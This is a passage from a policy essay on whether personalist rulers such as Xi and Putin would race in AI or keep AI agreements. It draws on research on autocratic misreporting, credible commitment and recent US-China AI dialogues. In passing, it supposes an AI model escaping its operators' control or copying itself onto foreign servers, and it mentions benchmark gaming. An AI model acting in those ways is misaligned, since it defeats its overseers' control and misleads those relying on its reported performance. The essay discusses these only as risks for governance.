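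Causation could also run the other way. A secret weapons program gives a ruler money that no colleague can audit and a reason to call his critics traitors, and war does much the same. Confrontation with the West after 2014 strengthened Putin as well as the security services. To avoid controlling for things that personal rule might itself cause, such as a country's record of disputes, Way and Weeks use the number of neighbors as a stand-in for danger. This is sensible, but Israel and Luxembourg have similar numbers of neighbors and face very different threats. The result still holds when they add rivalries and disputes to the models, and when they compare each country only with itself at other times, so reverse causation probably doesn't explain all of it.

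The newest extension of this research covers states that could build nuclear weapons but haven't. Personalist regimes in this group are also more likely to start conflicts.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

A nuclear weapon is useful even to the ninth country that builds one. North Korea's small arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous, although the American arsenal is vastly larger. AI dominance, by contrast, can go to one country at most. The personalist ruler Way and Weeks describe wants something of his own that foreigners can't take away and that makes him harder to overthrow, which resembles AI sovereignty more than a race for AI dominance. Putin's sovereign models and Xi's domestic chips fit that description well. On this reading, the nuclear evidence predicts that both men will insist on having their own AI almost regardless of the sacrifices, but it is a much weaker guide to whether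 they will try to overtake the United States.

The point about scientists and soldiers may apply more strongly to AI. Xi has removed most of his high command and presumably can't fully trust the officers he promotes next. Drones and software that need fewer officers would let him build military power without giving it to people who might use it against him. He would value that even if the technology gave China no advantage over other countries.

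Companies make it harder to compare AI with nuclear programs. Governments ran nearly all nuclear programs in secret, and a ruler could start or stop one with an order. Alibaba and DeepSeek would be building AI whoever led China, and American companies started the present race under a democratic government. Every large country now has an AI industry, so we can't infer anything about a ruler from the fact that his country has one. The studies can only help us understand narrower decisions that a ruler controls, such as how much risk to tolerate or whether to sign a treaty.

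Personalist rulers also carry out their projects badly. Way and Weeks expect the habits that ruin these rulers' armies to slow down their nuclear programs too. Libya, for example, spent three decades on its program without getting a bomb. A ruler who fills a ministry with loyalists, or arrests its experienced officials, may be more eager than other rulers to race but less able to win. If he doesn't realize that he is less able to win, he will race at odds he would otherwise have rejected.

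### What happens to leaders who lose or give in

All of this assumes that personalist rulers survive failure. According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, leaders' chances of losing office after a defeat depend on whether people hold them responsible for entering the war and whether the country's institutions make them easy to remove. Autocracies vary greatly in how easy their leaders are to remove. Xi and Putin have announced AI policies in person for years and would find it hard to deny responsibility for them, so their protection has to come from being hard to remove.

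A leader also cares about what happens to him after he leaves. In historical data that Hein Goemans and his colleagues collected, roughly four in five leaders forced from office then suffered exile, prison or death, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who left by regular means. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans treat the two kinds of exit as separate risks. After studying more than 80 years of conflicts, they conclude that leaders who fear a coup or a revolt have little to lose and may fight to survive, while those who expect a regular exit, such as losing an election, gain little from starting a conflict.

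Unlike Weeks, Chiozza and Goemans see the danger in a frightened ruler. Both findings can be true, because a personalist ruler can be safe for years and then face a violent end if his luck turns. The purges in China might therefore be dangerous in two ways. If they have made Xi safer, he has less to fear from a failed gamble, and if they reflect real fear of a coup, he may want a conflict to strengthen his position. But an AI race would help him against a coup much less than a war would, because a war lets a ruler send dangerous officers to the front and rally the public, while an AI race takes place mostly in data centers.

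*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, by Debs and Goemans, is the clearest challenge to the idea that unpunished rulers are reckless. They model a leader who can fight or make concessions, and find that he is more willing to concede when his hold on office depends less on the outcome and when he would suffer less after losing office. A ruler who could survive a defeat can usually survive a compromise too. They also report that the theory correctly predicts which kinds of autocracy get into wars.

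Saddam Hussein's rule supports both sides of the argument. He invaded Iran in 1980, partly to overturn a border treaty, and the war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. In August 1990, having just invaded Kuwait, he needed quiet on the Iranian border and offered Iran the old treaty terms again. He had given up what the war was for, and nobody in Baghdad could punish him for it. He then lost in Kuwait and still ruled for another 12 years. Being hard to remove let him start two disastrous wars, but it also let him drop his claims against Iran in a single letter. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program almost as abruptly in December 2003.

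Because elites can't easily punish a personalist ruler for backing down, other states have less reason to believe his threats. Personalist regimes are less successful than democracies and most other autocracies at showing resolve in military disputes.

In the race-or-settle inequality, Debs and Goemans's argument concerns s, the ruler's chance of keeping office after a settlement. Suppose two rulers care little about supremacy, so g is 0.05 for both. A ruler with d at 0.1 and a 99% chance of surviving a settlement will race only if he has at least a 60% chance of winning. A ruler with d at 0.8 and a 60% chance of surviving a settlement needs only a 47% chance. Here the ruler who faces less punishment is more cautious, because he can settle with little risk to his hold on office and has little to gain from winning.

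So the effect of personal rule depends heavily on what the ruler wants. Immunity from punishment makes it less risky for him to race if he longs to come first, or to settle if he mainly wants to stay in office. The cross-national studies suggest that the first effect has been somewhat stronger on average, at least for starting disputes and nuclear programs. But researchers are more likely to record a war that a dictator started than one he quietly decided to avoid, and average results are a weak guide to Xi and Putin in particular.

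### How officials in autocracies distort reports

Bad information could make even a ruler with modest aims take a reckless gamble, and it is a general problem in autocracies. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies report a larger increase in output than democracies do. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 4% would appear as 5.4%.

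A government may publish false figures while its leader sees the true ones, so this doesn't prove that dictators fool themselves. Internal communications from the Chinese bureaucracy provide better evidence. *Concealing Corruption* (2018), by Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, uses them to compare the complaints citizens posted publicly online with what a monitoring agency reported to higher officials. The agency systematically concealed complaints of corruption that implicated lower officials or people with ties to them. It rarely lied outright and mostly left the wrongdoing out of its reports.

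An omission is safer for an official than a lie, because everything he has written is true. It is also harder to detect, because the ruler can check a suspicious number but can't notice that a report leaves out a problem unless he already knows about it.

Chinese leaders know that local officials report false figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that provincial growth figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace later found, in *Juking the Stats?* (2016), that the gap between provinces' reported growth and their electricity use tended to widen around changes of provincial leadership, when officials had most to gain from looking successful. In January 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that cities and counties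 there had inflated their reported revenue by around 20% from 2011 to 2014.

The most destructive case was the Great Leap Forward. In 1958 Mao wanted Chinese agriculture and industry to grow at an unheard-of pace, and local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced that China had produced 375 million tons of grain that year, nearly double the 195 million of 1957, but the real figure was about 200 million.

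Because the false figure made it seem that China had more grain than it could eat, planners moved peasants into steelmaking and other work. On a visit to a model county in August 1958, Mao asked what the people there would do with so much food and suggested that they might plant less. The area sown with grain fell by about 9% the following year, and the harvest dropped to 170 million tons. The state still collected about 67 million tons of it, or 40%, because it had based its quotas on inflated harvest figures. It also exported more than 4 million tons while people in the countryside were starving.

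Mao had set out to double steel output in one year, to 10.7 million tons, and tens of millions of people built small furnaces in fields and courtyards. Officials reported 11 million tons, of which about 3 million were useless. Good news about grain led Mao to put less effort into farming when he should have put in more, and it freed labor for a steel race that China could not win.

Mao had a chance to correct the mistake. By the spring of 1959 he knew that many of the figures were inflated, and he wrote to local officials asking them to tell the truth. That July the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote a private letter to Mao describing some of the damage he had seen in the countryside. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and replaced him. A campaign against other doubters followed, and officials went back to reporting good harvests. A ruler who asks for honesty and then punishes it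 is probably worse off than one who never asks, because everyone has seen him punish it.

Personal rule makes such mistakes more likely, though democracies also go to war on bad intelligence. A minister in a democracy can resign and explain why in a newspaper without being killed or jailed. Putin's officials could not do that before the invasion of Ukraine, and Xi's have just watched colleagues go to prison for disloyalty.

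### Would a ruler know that his AI was behind?

The quality of an AI model is easier to check than the size of a harvest. Anyone in Beijing with access to an American model can give it the same task as a Chinese one and compare the answers. Foreign organizations publish rankings, and customers abroad switch to whatever works best. Chinese AI companies also compete with each other and would readily tell an official about a rival's weaknesses. Xi can therefore learn roughly where China stands if he wants to, and his remark in 2025 about "shortcomings and weaknesses" suggests he had heard at least some bad news.

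Still, an official who wanted to please him could do so without lying, by reporting Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap has almost closed, and leaving out Epoch AI's less flattering estimate. Companies can also train their models on questions similar to those in a well-known test, which raises the score more than it improves the model. And no public ranking covers systems that foreign companies have not released.

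Chips are harder for a ruler to judge than chatbots. In 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin, which a panel of experts praised as a breakthrough. He received more than 100 million yuan in public money to develop it further. The first chip was a Motorola product with the name scratched off. An anonymous post on a university message board exposed Chen in January 2006, and officials confirmed the fraud four months later.

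Xi depends on others to tell him how good Huawei's chips are and how soon they will improve. The engineers, the company and the industry ministry all have reasons to give him optimistic answers. So he may be in a hurry even though the H200s were left in Hong Kong, because he may wrongly believe that Chinese factories will soon supply chips that are just as good.

Putin has fewer ways to find out how Russian models compare with foreign ones. Sber and Yandex both need his favor, and neither gains much by telling him that the other is far behind the Americans, since he would soon ask about its own models. The working demonstrations he demanded in April may help a little, but they show only what their organizers have chosen, not how a foreign system would have done the same task.

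### Would he know that it was unsafe?

Danger is much harder to see than a lag. There is no agreed ranking of which model is most likely to escape its operators' control, and a dangerous system may behave well until it does harm. The first people to notice a problem would probably be engineers at a company. Their warning would have to go through managers who want to release the product, then local officials who have promised growth, and so on up to Xi.

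After local officials hid the SARS outbreak of 2003, China tried to get around this problem by building a computer network through which hospitals could report unusual infections straight to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials told hospitals to go through them first, and the network did not alert Beijing in time. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Wuhan's official case count stayed at 41 for almost a week in mid-January 2020, while the province held its annual political meeting.

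The warning systems that Xi wants for AI could help, and they are more than Putin has publicly asked for. But they depend on people being willing to report problems. The experts who lecture the Politburo can explain the risks in general, but they can't know what happened last week in a company's laboratory. If a Chinese company reported a serious failure of its own and kept both its license and its managers, that would be good evidence that the systems work.

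### Whether a wrong belief leads to racing or resting

Suppose an estimate of China's chances of winning passes through five officials on its way to Xi, and each raises it by a tenth. A true 8% would reach him as 13%, just above the 12% at which he would race by the earlier estimate. If each official also cuts the estimated risk of a fatal accident by a fifth, a true 15% would reach him as 5%. Both errors make racing look better, even though each official told only small lies.

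If Xi corrected for this by dividing every figure by 1.6, he would read an honest official's 8% as 5%, and honest officials would soon learn to exaggerate like the others. To do better he needs information that doesn't come through the chain, such as the electricity figures Li Keqiang used.

The same amount of flattery would not make Putin race. If Russia's real chance of AI dominance is 1%, five slightly dishonest officials would raise his estimate only to 1.6%, far below the 13% at which he would race. They are more likely to persuade him that Russia's models are already good enough. If he believed Russia had a "global advantage," he would ease off, much as Mao did with grain. He would have no reason to race and little reason to accept limits or buy foreign systems.

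Flattery about China's current position can also keep Xi from racing. A ruler races when he thinks he is behind and can still catch up. If officials tell Xi that Chinese AI has already caught up and that Huawei will soon match Nvidia, he can keep spreading AI through the economy and leave the American chips in Hong Kong. Reports that exaggerate what a big push could achieve would instead make him race, and officials who want larger budgets have a motive to write them.

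Such officials may also exaggerate what rivals are doing, since reporting bad news about foreigners doesn't get them into trouble. In 1981 the Soviet leadership ordered KGB officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues sent ones they didn't believe. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. If Xi asked his intelligence services whether an American company was close to a decisive breakthrough, they would be blamed more for missing a breakthrough than for wrongly predicting one.

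For now, reassuring reports about Chinese progress probably do more to keep Xi patient than to make him race. That could change within weeks if an American system did something so spectacular that officials had to report it. Xi would suddenly learn that China was further behind than he had thought, and he would have to decide what to do with advice from the officials who had misinformed him. They would have a strong incentive to promise that China could still catch up.

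## Whether these rulers can make and keep an AI agreement

If an American breakthrough could push Xi into racing within weeks, other governments have good reason to reach an agreement with him before one happens. He and Putin could each sign an agreement quickly, but they could also abandon it, because nobody at home can stop them from doing either.

### Promises from a ruler nobody can hold to them

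A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it. Powerful rulers often can't make one. Lenders to England's seventeenth-century kings knew that no court could force a king to repay, so they lent little and charged high interest. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control of royal finances, and the crown could borrow more because it could no longer default whenever it liked. Over the next nine years the government's debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, according to Douglass North and Barry Weingast in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), and by the 1730s the government was paying about 3% interest, down from 14%.

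No parliament will hold Xi or Putin to an AI agreement, so each would keep it only as long as it suited him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 3 a year to a ruler while both sides keep it. If he secretly breaks it, he gets 5 a year until the other side finds out, and 1 a year after the deal collapses. He values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, partly because he may be dead or out of office by then. If his cheating would stay hidden for L years, keeping the deal is worth 3 / (1 − δ) to him and breaking it is worth (5 − 4δ^L) / (1 − δ). He therefore keeps his word when

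δ^L ≥ 0.5.

A ruler whose discount factor δ is 0.9 keeps the agreement if the other side would catch him cheating within six years. If he is ill or expects a coup, and his δ is only 0.7, the other side would have to catch him within one year. A ruler who feels safe is a better partner in this respect because he expects to be around to benefit from cooperation.

AI makes cheating more tempting because the cheater might get too far ahead for anyone to punish him. Let r be the chance that this happens before the other side finds out, so that he can keep the 5 a year indefinitely. He then keeps the agreement only if δ^L(1 − r) ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9, he cheats if r is above 44% when detection takes one year, or above 24% when it takes four.

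A determined ruler can make peace even when his own ministers object, as Anwar Sadat did in Egypt. His foreign minister resigned when he flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, and the next one resigned over the Camp David accords less than a year later. Sadat signed a treaty with Israel in March 1979, and Islamist soldiers killed him in October 1981. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty. Foreign observers were there to watch both armies, and Mubarak would have lost a great deal by breaking the treaty, because Egypt was getting the Sinai peninsula back and receiving large sums in American aid every year.

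Boris Yeltsin's promise to Ukraine had no such support. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when the country gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory. Ukraine handed over the last warheads in 1996, so Russia already had everything it wanted from the deal when Putin annexed Crimea in 2014.

American promises have weaknesses too. Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after the Obama administration negotiated it, and his own successor could abandon his agreements after his term ends in January 2029. A ruler also has to consider whether a deal would make him easier to overthrow. Libya's Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003. Eight years later, NATO aircraft attacked his convoy and rebels killed him. Putin complained on Russian television about the part American drones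 played in the attack.

### Whether autocrats keep their word

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez, in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), start from three reasons democracies are thought to make good partners: their leaders can lose office for breaking promises, their institutions make policies hard to reverse, and foreigners can see what their governments are doing. All three apply more to one-party regimes than to personalist ones. Using a large set of events drawn from news reports between 1990 and 2004, Mattes and Rodríguez find that one-party regimes also cooperate more with other states than personalist or military regimes do.

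Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, similarly finds that regimes dominated by a party fight each other about as rarely as democracies do. Both results are more reassuring about China under Hu Jintao than under Xi, and neither is reassuring about Putin. News reports of friendly or hostile acts are also a poor guide to whether a government would obey a secret limit on training AI models.

Studies of military alliances bear more directly on whether a successor would keep an agreement. In 2009 Ashley Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a new leader who depends on different groups of supporters than his predecessor did is more likely to break his country's alliances, but mainly if the country isn't a democracy. Xi's successor will probably come from the Party and need the support of many of the same people. Putin's might be a general, a technocrat or a former bodyguard, so foreigners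 have less idea which of Putin's promises he would keep.

Elites can punish a ruler for breaking his word only if they can see it and can act together against him. Personalist rulers work hard to prevent both. The public might disapprove instead. In survey experiments in China, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that people thought less of their government if it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. But they liked vague bluster, even when nothing came of it. A nationalist who would be angry if Xi backed down over an island would probably not be angry if he secretly trained a larger model than a treaty allowed.

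The penalty for breaking an agreement therefore has to come from abroad. In September 2015, while Washington was threatening sanctions, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, though the fall had begun before the agreement. Xi was reorganizing the army at the time and had his own reasons to rein in officers who hacked for profit. In late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. China seems to have kept the promise while it suited Xi and the threat of sanctions was fresh, and nobody in Beijing visibly suffered for breaking it.

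### What Xi has agreed with Washington

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was Xi's first agreement with an American president on military AI, and both governments published the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so after Lima Russia was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that had not made one.

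Xi gave up nothing by pledging to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In China the order has to come from the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, and a man who has removed most of his generals would be very unlikely to hand that decision to a machine. The pledge doesn't cover the software that might warn him of an attack. If an AI system raised an alarm and he had ten minutes to respond, the decision would formally be his, but he would have little besides the alarm to base it on.

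Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials took up the subject again during trade negotiations in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, though diplomats had held a separate one in Geneva in May 2024. The trade mechanism brings in officials who meet often and have the leaders' attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

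After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments published parallel lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The American wording is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints it beside the Chinese text. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments' accounts of that meeting differed more.

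| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| September: next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| November: military use | No major military operation without human involvement | Not mentioned |
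| November: human control | Included in the military understanding | AI should always remain under human control |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list doesn't include it. Xinhua's Korean-language service used it in November, but only when summarizing Trump's request for closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence."

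The difference over military AI matters more. The American account comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who described the understanding in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne quotes two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A commander who sent out a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but not the first.

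Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither version. It reports that Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and for human control of AI in general, much as he had in Washington. He may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have read a military promise into a general remark. China published the nuclear sentence in 2024, so its silence this time is some evidence that Xi had not agreed to anything so definite. In February 2026 China and the United States had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, which 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain signed.

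China's earlier proposals on autonomous weapons suggest that Xi might have to give up little. In 2022 its diplomats suggested banning lethal weapons that are fully autonomous, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and change their own behavior in unexpected ways. A weapon would need all of these features to be banned, and few generals would want such a weapon. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

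### An incident line without a definition of an incident

The September agreement doesn't limit what either country can develop. It sets no ceiling on computing power, requires no tests before a company releases a model, and gives neither side a way to check on the other. Its most practical part is the channel for incidents, which some people have compared to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the two governments have not published an account of which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other.

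American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). That threshold leaves a lot to judgment. A model that copied itself onto foreign servers would probably count, but a failed attempt in a laboratory might not, although that warning would be more useful because there would still be time to act. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

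An AI agreement also needs officials who will answer when the other side calls. In August 2022 Beijing canceled several sets of talks between the Chinese and American militaries to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The talks resumed only after Xi met Biden that November. Chinese officials were also slow to answer during a crisis over an American spy plane in 2001, long before Xi took power, so personal rule can't be the whole explanation, but it makes the problem worse. An official who told Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its operators would be admitting a failure to a rival, and would be very unwise to do so before Xi approved it.

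In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military talks as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." Regular talks would help, since officials who talk every month need less courage to report bad news. But Xi canceled such talks in 2022 and could do so again over Taiwan.

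It is unclear whether the US and China held their promised AI dialogue in November as planned. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent announced on 11 November that the two countries had launched it, but six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. Neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor China's summary of the meeting mentions a session. The officials may have met quietly, or they may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the dialogue.

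Xi and Trump intend to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their main unfinished business is a tariff truce and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could give the AI talks a timetable. A joint text on military AI in Miami would be the simplest way to confirm Bessent's account, since even one sentence in both languages would be harder to deny than a remark on television.

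Xi could not have got much more from Trump even if he had wanted to. Trump had rejected global control of AI at the United Nations and said that China's position was also to leave the technology alone. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

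Trump was partly right about China. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September for the leading companies to slow down, China's leadership and its media accused him of fearmongering to preserve America's lead. But China does want international rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing seems to oppose a pause that would keep it in second place and to favor rules that it would help write. It can safely ask for such rules as long as Washington refuses, so its request is not good evidence of what it would accept.

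### Putin's record on arms control

Putin has much more experience than Xi of both accepting real limits and dropping them. The New START treaty, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two countries made 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020. American officers were still counting warheads at Russian missile bases after Putin annexed Crimea.

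Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Western countries were helping Ukraine attack Russia's nuclear bomber bases while demanding to inspect them. Both houses of parliament approved the suspension the next day. The US Senate had taken eight months to consent to the treaty in 2010, and 26 senators voted against it. Nobody of importance in Russia objected to the suspension, so it did Putin no visible political harm at home.

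Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin's offer would have kept the limits without inspections. Russia had little need to build more warheads while it was paying for a war, so he would probably have stayed within the limits anyway.

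Putin made a similar offer about computers in September 2020, proposing that Russia and the United States promise not to interfere in each other's elections and sign an agreement on preventing incidents in cyberspace, like the 1972 agreement between their navies. American intelligence agencies had already found that he ordered interference in the 2016 election, which he denied. Because no one could prove who was behind an attack, he could have signed the promise and gone on denying that he had broken it.

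Russia has been more openly hostile to limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that expressed concern about such weapons and asked the secretary-general for a report. Russia voted against it, and China abstained. A year later 166 countries supported further talks, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed them. In 2025 the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

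Russian diplomats prefer to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others want. The diplomats argue that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia is using more and more autonomy in its drones in Ukraine and needs it now, so it would lose more from a ban on autonomous weapons than from limits on frontier models, which it doesn't have.

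### Whether Russia wants a seat, a veto or a share

Putin's proposals for international cooperation all give Russia a role. Russia is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, has promoted an AI alliance among the BRICS countries and their partners, and joined the alliance announced in Astana in May. IFES, an organization that supports elections, observes that membership of international bodies can make authoritarian practices look more legitimate. Autocrats often prefer to influence such bodies from within rather than leave them. Meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was itself a reward for Putin, who is wanted by the International Criminal Court.

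Paul Bochtler used almost 15,000 draft United Nations resolutions to study cooperation between autocracies. He treats co-sponsoring a resolution as a signal that takes relatively high effort to send, and it does take diplomatic work. In 2024 China and the United States even co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI. But Russia's draft against AI monopolies requires nothing from Russia's army or companies, so sponsoring it gave other governments little evidence of what Putin would give up.

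Putin wants a veto over any agreement that could restrain Russia, which is why he prefers Geneva and insists that Russia set its own standards for its models. He talks about sharing AI mostly on behalf of poorer countries. Russia could also use a share, particularly of advanced chips, but he would have to trust the supplier, which he has told Russians for years not to do. He therefore wants a seat first and a veto second, and would accept a share only if nobody could switch it off.

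The United States and China could leave Putin out of an AI agreement, since Russia has too little computing power to upset it on its own. But Russia has cheap energy and plenty of land. If an agreement limited data centers in China and America, companies from either country might want to build in Siberia. Putin could ask for something in return for refusing them, and this may be the most leverage he has in AI.

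### Which deals suit each man

Both rulers can readily sign statements like the one on nuclear weapons. A ruler planning to race would sign them too, so a signature doesn't show that he intends to hold back. The statements can still help officials, who can quote them when arguing against a dangerous project, and a government that refuses to repeat an old pledge gives others a warning.

Agreements that confer rank are worth more to Xi and Putin than to their countries. By the earlier estimate, Xi has a 3% chance of losing office over a settlement, and he would race if his chance of winning were above 12%. If recognition as America's equal is worth 0.05 to him, a tenth of the bonus for supremacy, that threshold rises to about 20%. A summit in Beijing, a joint chairmanship or a treaty signed by both leaders would require little of the United States and might make Xi noticeably less willing to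 race. The agreement would also have to keep giving him something, because he would have less reason to comply once the ceremony was over.

Inspections would have the opposite effect. If letting foreigners into Chinese data centers doubled Xi's risk of losing office to 6%, his threshold would fall to about 7%. With both recognition and inspections, it would be 14.5%, slightly above where it started. So Xi might accept inspections as part of a grand bargain between equals, even though he would reject them as a technical measure on their own. China has set a partial precedent by letting international inspectors into its chemical plants since the late 1990s. But it joined the treaty that requires those inspections under Jiang Zemin, alongside most of the world, and chemical plants contain fewer secrets than the computers of Alibaba or the army.

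Less intrusive checks would be easier for him to accept. The first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites because Moscow would not admit inspectors. Satellites can also find large data centers and estimate how much power they use. They can't show what the chips inside are doing or count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they would suit a limit on the size of data centers better than one on dangerous experiments. A size limit would be a real sacrifice for the country planning to build the most, currently the United States.

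Putin accepted inspections when they came with equality. New START treated Russia as America's only peer and let Russian officers see American missiles. He has no such parity to offer in AI. Americans would learn little from inspecting Sber's data centers, and they would not open their own in exchange. In the earlier example, he refused a settlement once its danger rose from 2% to 3%. The same small prize in rank, 0.05, would raise the settlement's value to him from 0.97 to about 1.02, above the 0.975 he gets from racing, and he would accept. But Washington and Beijing would have to want his signature enough to give him that rank.

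The surest way to hold either man to a bargain would be to deliver his reward in installments, as the United States did with Egypt. China could receive chipmaking machines, and the parts and servicing they need, as long as it kept its promises. Russia could receive chips on the same terms. The supplier could stop at the first sign of cheating, so L would be short and the penalty would not depend on anyone in Beijing or Moscow. But both men have spent years trying to escape this kind of dependence. The more AI sovereignty they achieve, the less other countries could punish them for breaking a deal.
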